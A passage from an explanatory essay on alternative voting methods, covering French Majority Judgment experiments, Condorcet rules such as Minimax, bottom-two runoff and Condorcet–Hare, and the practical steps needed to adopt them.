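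The most useful recent experiment took place online in April 2022, just before the first round of the French presidential election. Lebon, Baujard and colleagues (2026) report in *Dataset Description* that 1,972 people took part, from a sample designed to represent the French population. All of them tried approval voting, then 970 used Majority Judgment and 1,002 used evaluative voting. The Majority Judgment ballot had six grades, with a note that a blank would count as the lowest.

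Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2025), in *2022 French Presidential Election*, found that two of the three alternative methods ranked the candidates in much the same order as the official vote, clearly unlike similar French experiments since 2002. The large changes of order at Orsay may therefore be due as much to the candidates of 2007 as to the voting rule. They also warn that Majority Judgment results may show strong discontinuities, which supports Fabre's objection that a few changed grades can move a candidate a long way.

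Majority Judgment has not become the usual method on the French left since the Primaire Populaire. In October 2025, the French Green party chose an ordinary vote for one name, with up to two rounds, to select a presidential candidate (Les Écologistes, 2025). A year later, Raphaël Glucksmann won the joint primary of the Socialist Party and Place Publique with 66.17% in the first round (Public Sénat, *Victoire de Glucksmann à la primaire*, 2026), which suggests that it was also an ordinary vote. None of the uses of Majority Judgment that Laraki lists was an election to public office.

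### Kemeny–Young and simpler Condorcet rules

No public election seems to have used Kemeny–Young. Marquette tried a Condorcet rule in the 1920s, but it was Nanson's, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with low Borda scores. Kemeny–Young is better suited to merging lists, such as search results, where people want a complete ranking.

Tideman thinks Condorcet rules have failed to spread because they look complicated, because it is unclear what to do when there is no Condorcet winner, and because their supporters have never agreed on one version. The disagreement matters little in practice. Cycles are so rare that he considers the choice of a method for breaking them hardly more important than the choice of a tie-break under plurality.

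A city that wants the winner Kemeny–Young would choose can therefore use a simpler rule. Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, can be written into law in one sentence and needs only the pairwise table. The two rules can choose different winners only when there is a cycle and at least four candidates are running. Minimax can then occasionally elect a candidate who is not in the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it, but the law can prevent this by restricting the choice to that group.

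Bottom-two runoff is closer to IRV. In each round, officials compare the two candidates with the fewest votes and eliminate the one who loses the pairwise count. In the 100-voter election, the bottom two are Ben with 35 and Cleo with 25. Cleo beats Ben by 65 to 35, so Ben is eliminated, and Cleo then beats Ada by 60 to 40. A Condorcet winner never loses a pairwise count, and so always wins the election.

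Condorcet–Hare uses an IRV count only if there is no Condorcet winner. The table compares the three rules, using the earlier example in which A's supporters buried C. The resistance figures come from the German surveys.

| Rule | Winner of a three-way cycle | Winner after the burying | Resistance to strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | The candidate with the smallest defeat | A | 84.6% |
| Bottom-two runoff | The candidate with the most first choices | A | 80.0% |
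| Condorcet–Hare | The IRV winner | C | 98.0% |

Burying works under the first two rules but fails under Condorcet–Hare, because the IRV count still elects C. The three rules are almost equally good at electing the candidate whom voters rate highest overall, with scores between 95.15% and 95.19%. Condorcet–Hare therefore looks like the best of the three for a public election, unless officials want a rule that doesn't require the full ballots. Minimax never needs them, and the other two need them only when there is a cycle.

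### What would have to change

IRV has a large practical advantage wherever it is already legal. Officials have the ballots, equipment and procedures, and voters have some experience of ranking. A place that uses IRV could adopt a Condorcet rule without changing the ballot, but it would need a new law and new counting software. It would also have to persuade voters to accept a second reform, and many opponents of IRV already call it confusing.

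Majority Judgment requires more decisions before the first vote. The law has to specify the question, the grades, how blanks are treated and how ties are broken, and officials have to teach voters how to use a ballot that few have seen. English has suitable words for the grades. In 2016 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether each presidential candidate would be a great, good, average, poor or terrible president, and Laraki considers this a reasonable scale. Pew also let people say that they had never heard of a candidate, as 9% did for John Kasich that March. On a real ballot, the law would have to specify whether that answer counted as "terrible".

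Places that are unsure which rule to use could start by collecting evidence without changing how winners are chosen. An election office that uses IRV can publish the pairwise table with its results, which would show in each election whether the Condorcet winner had lost. Testing Majority Judgment is harder because voters have to grade the candidates on a second ballot, as they did at Orsay. Tideman expects that different places will need to gain experience with several methods before anyone can be confident about their relative merits.
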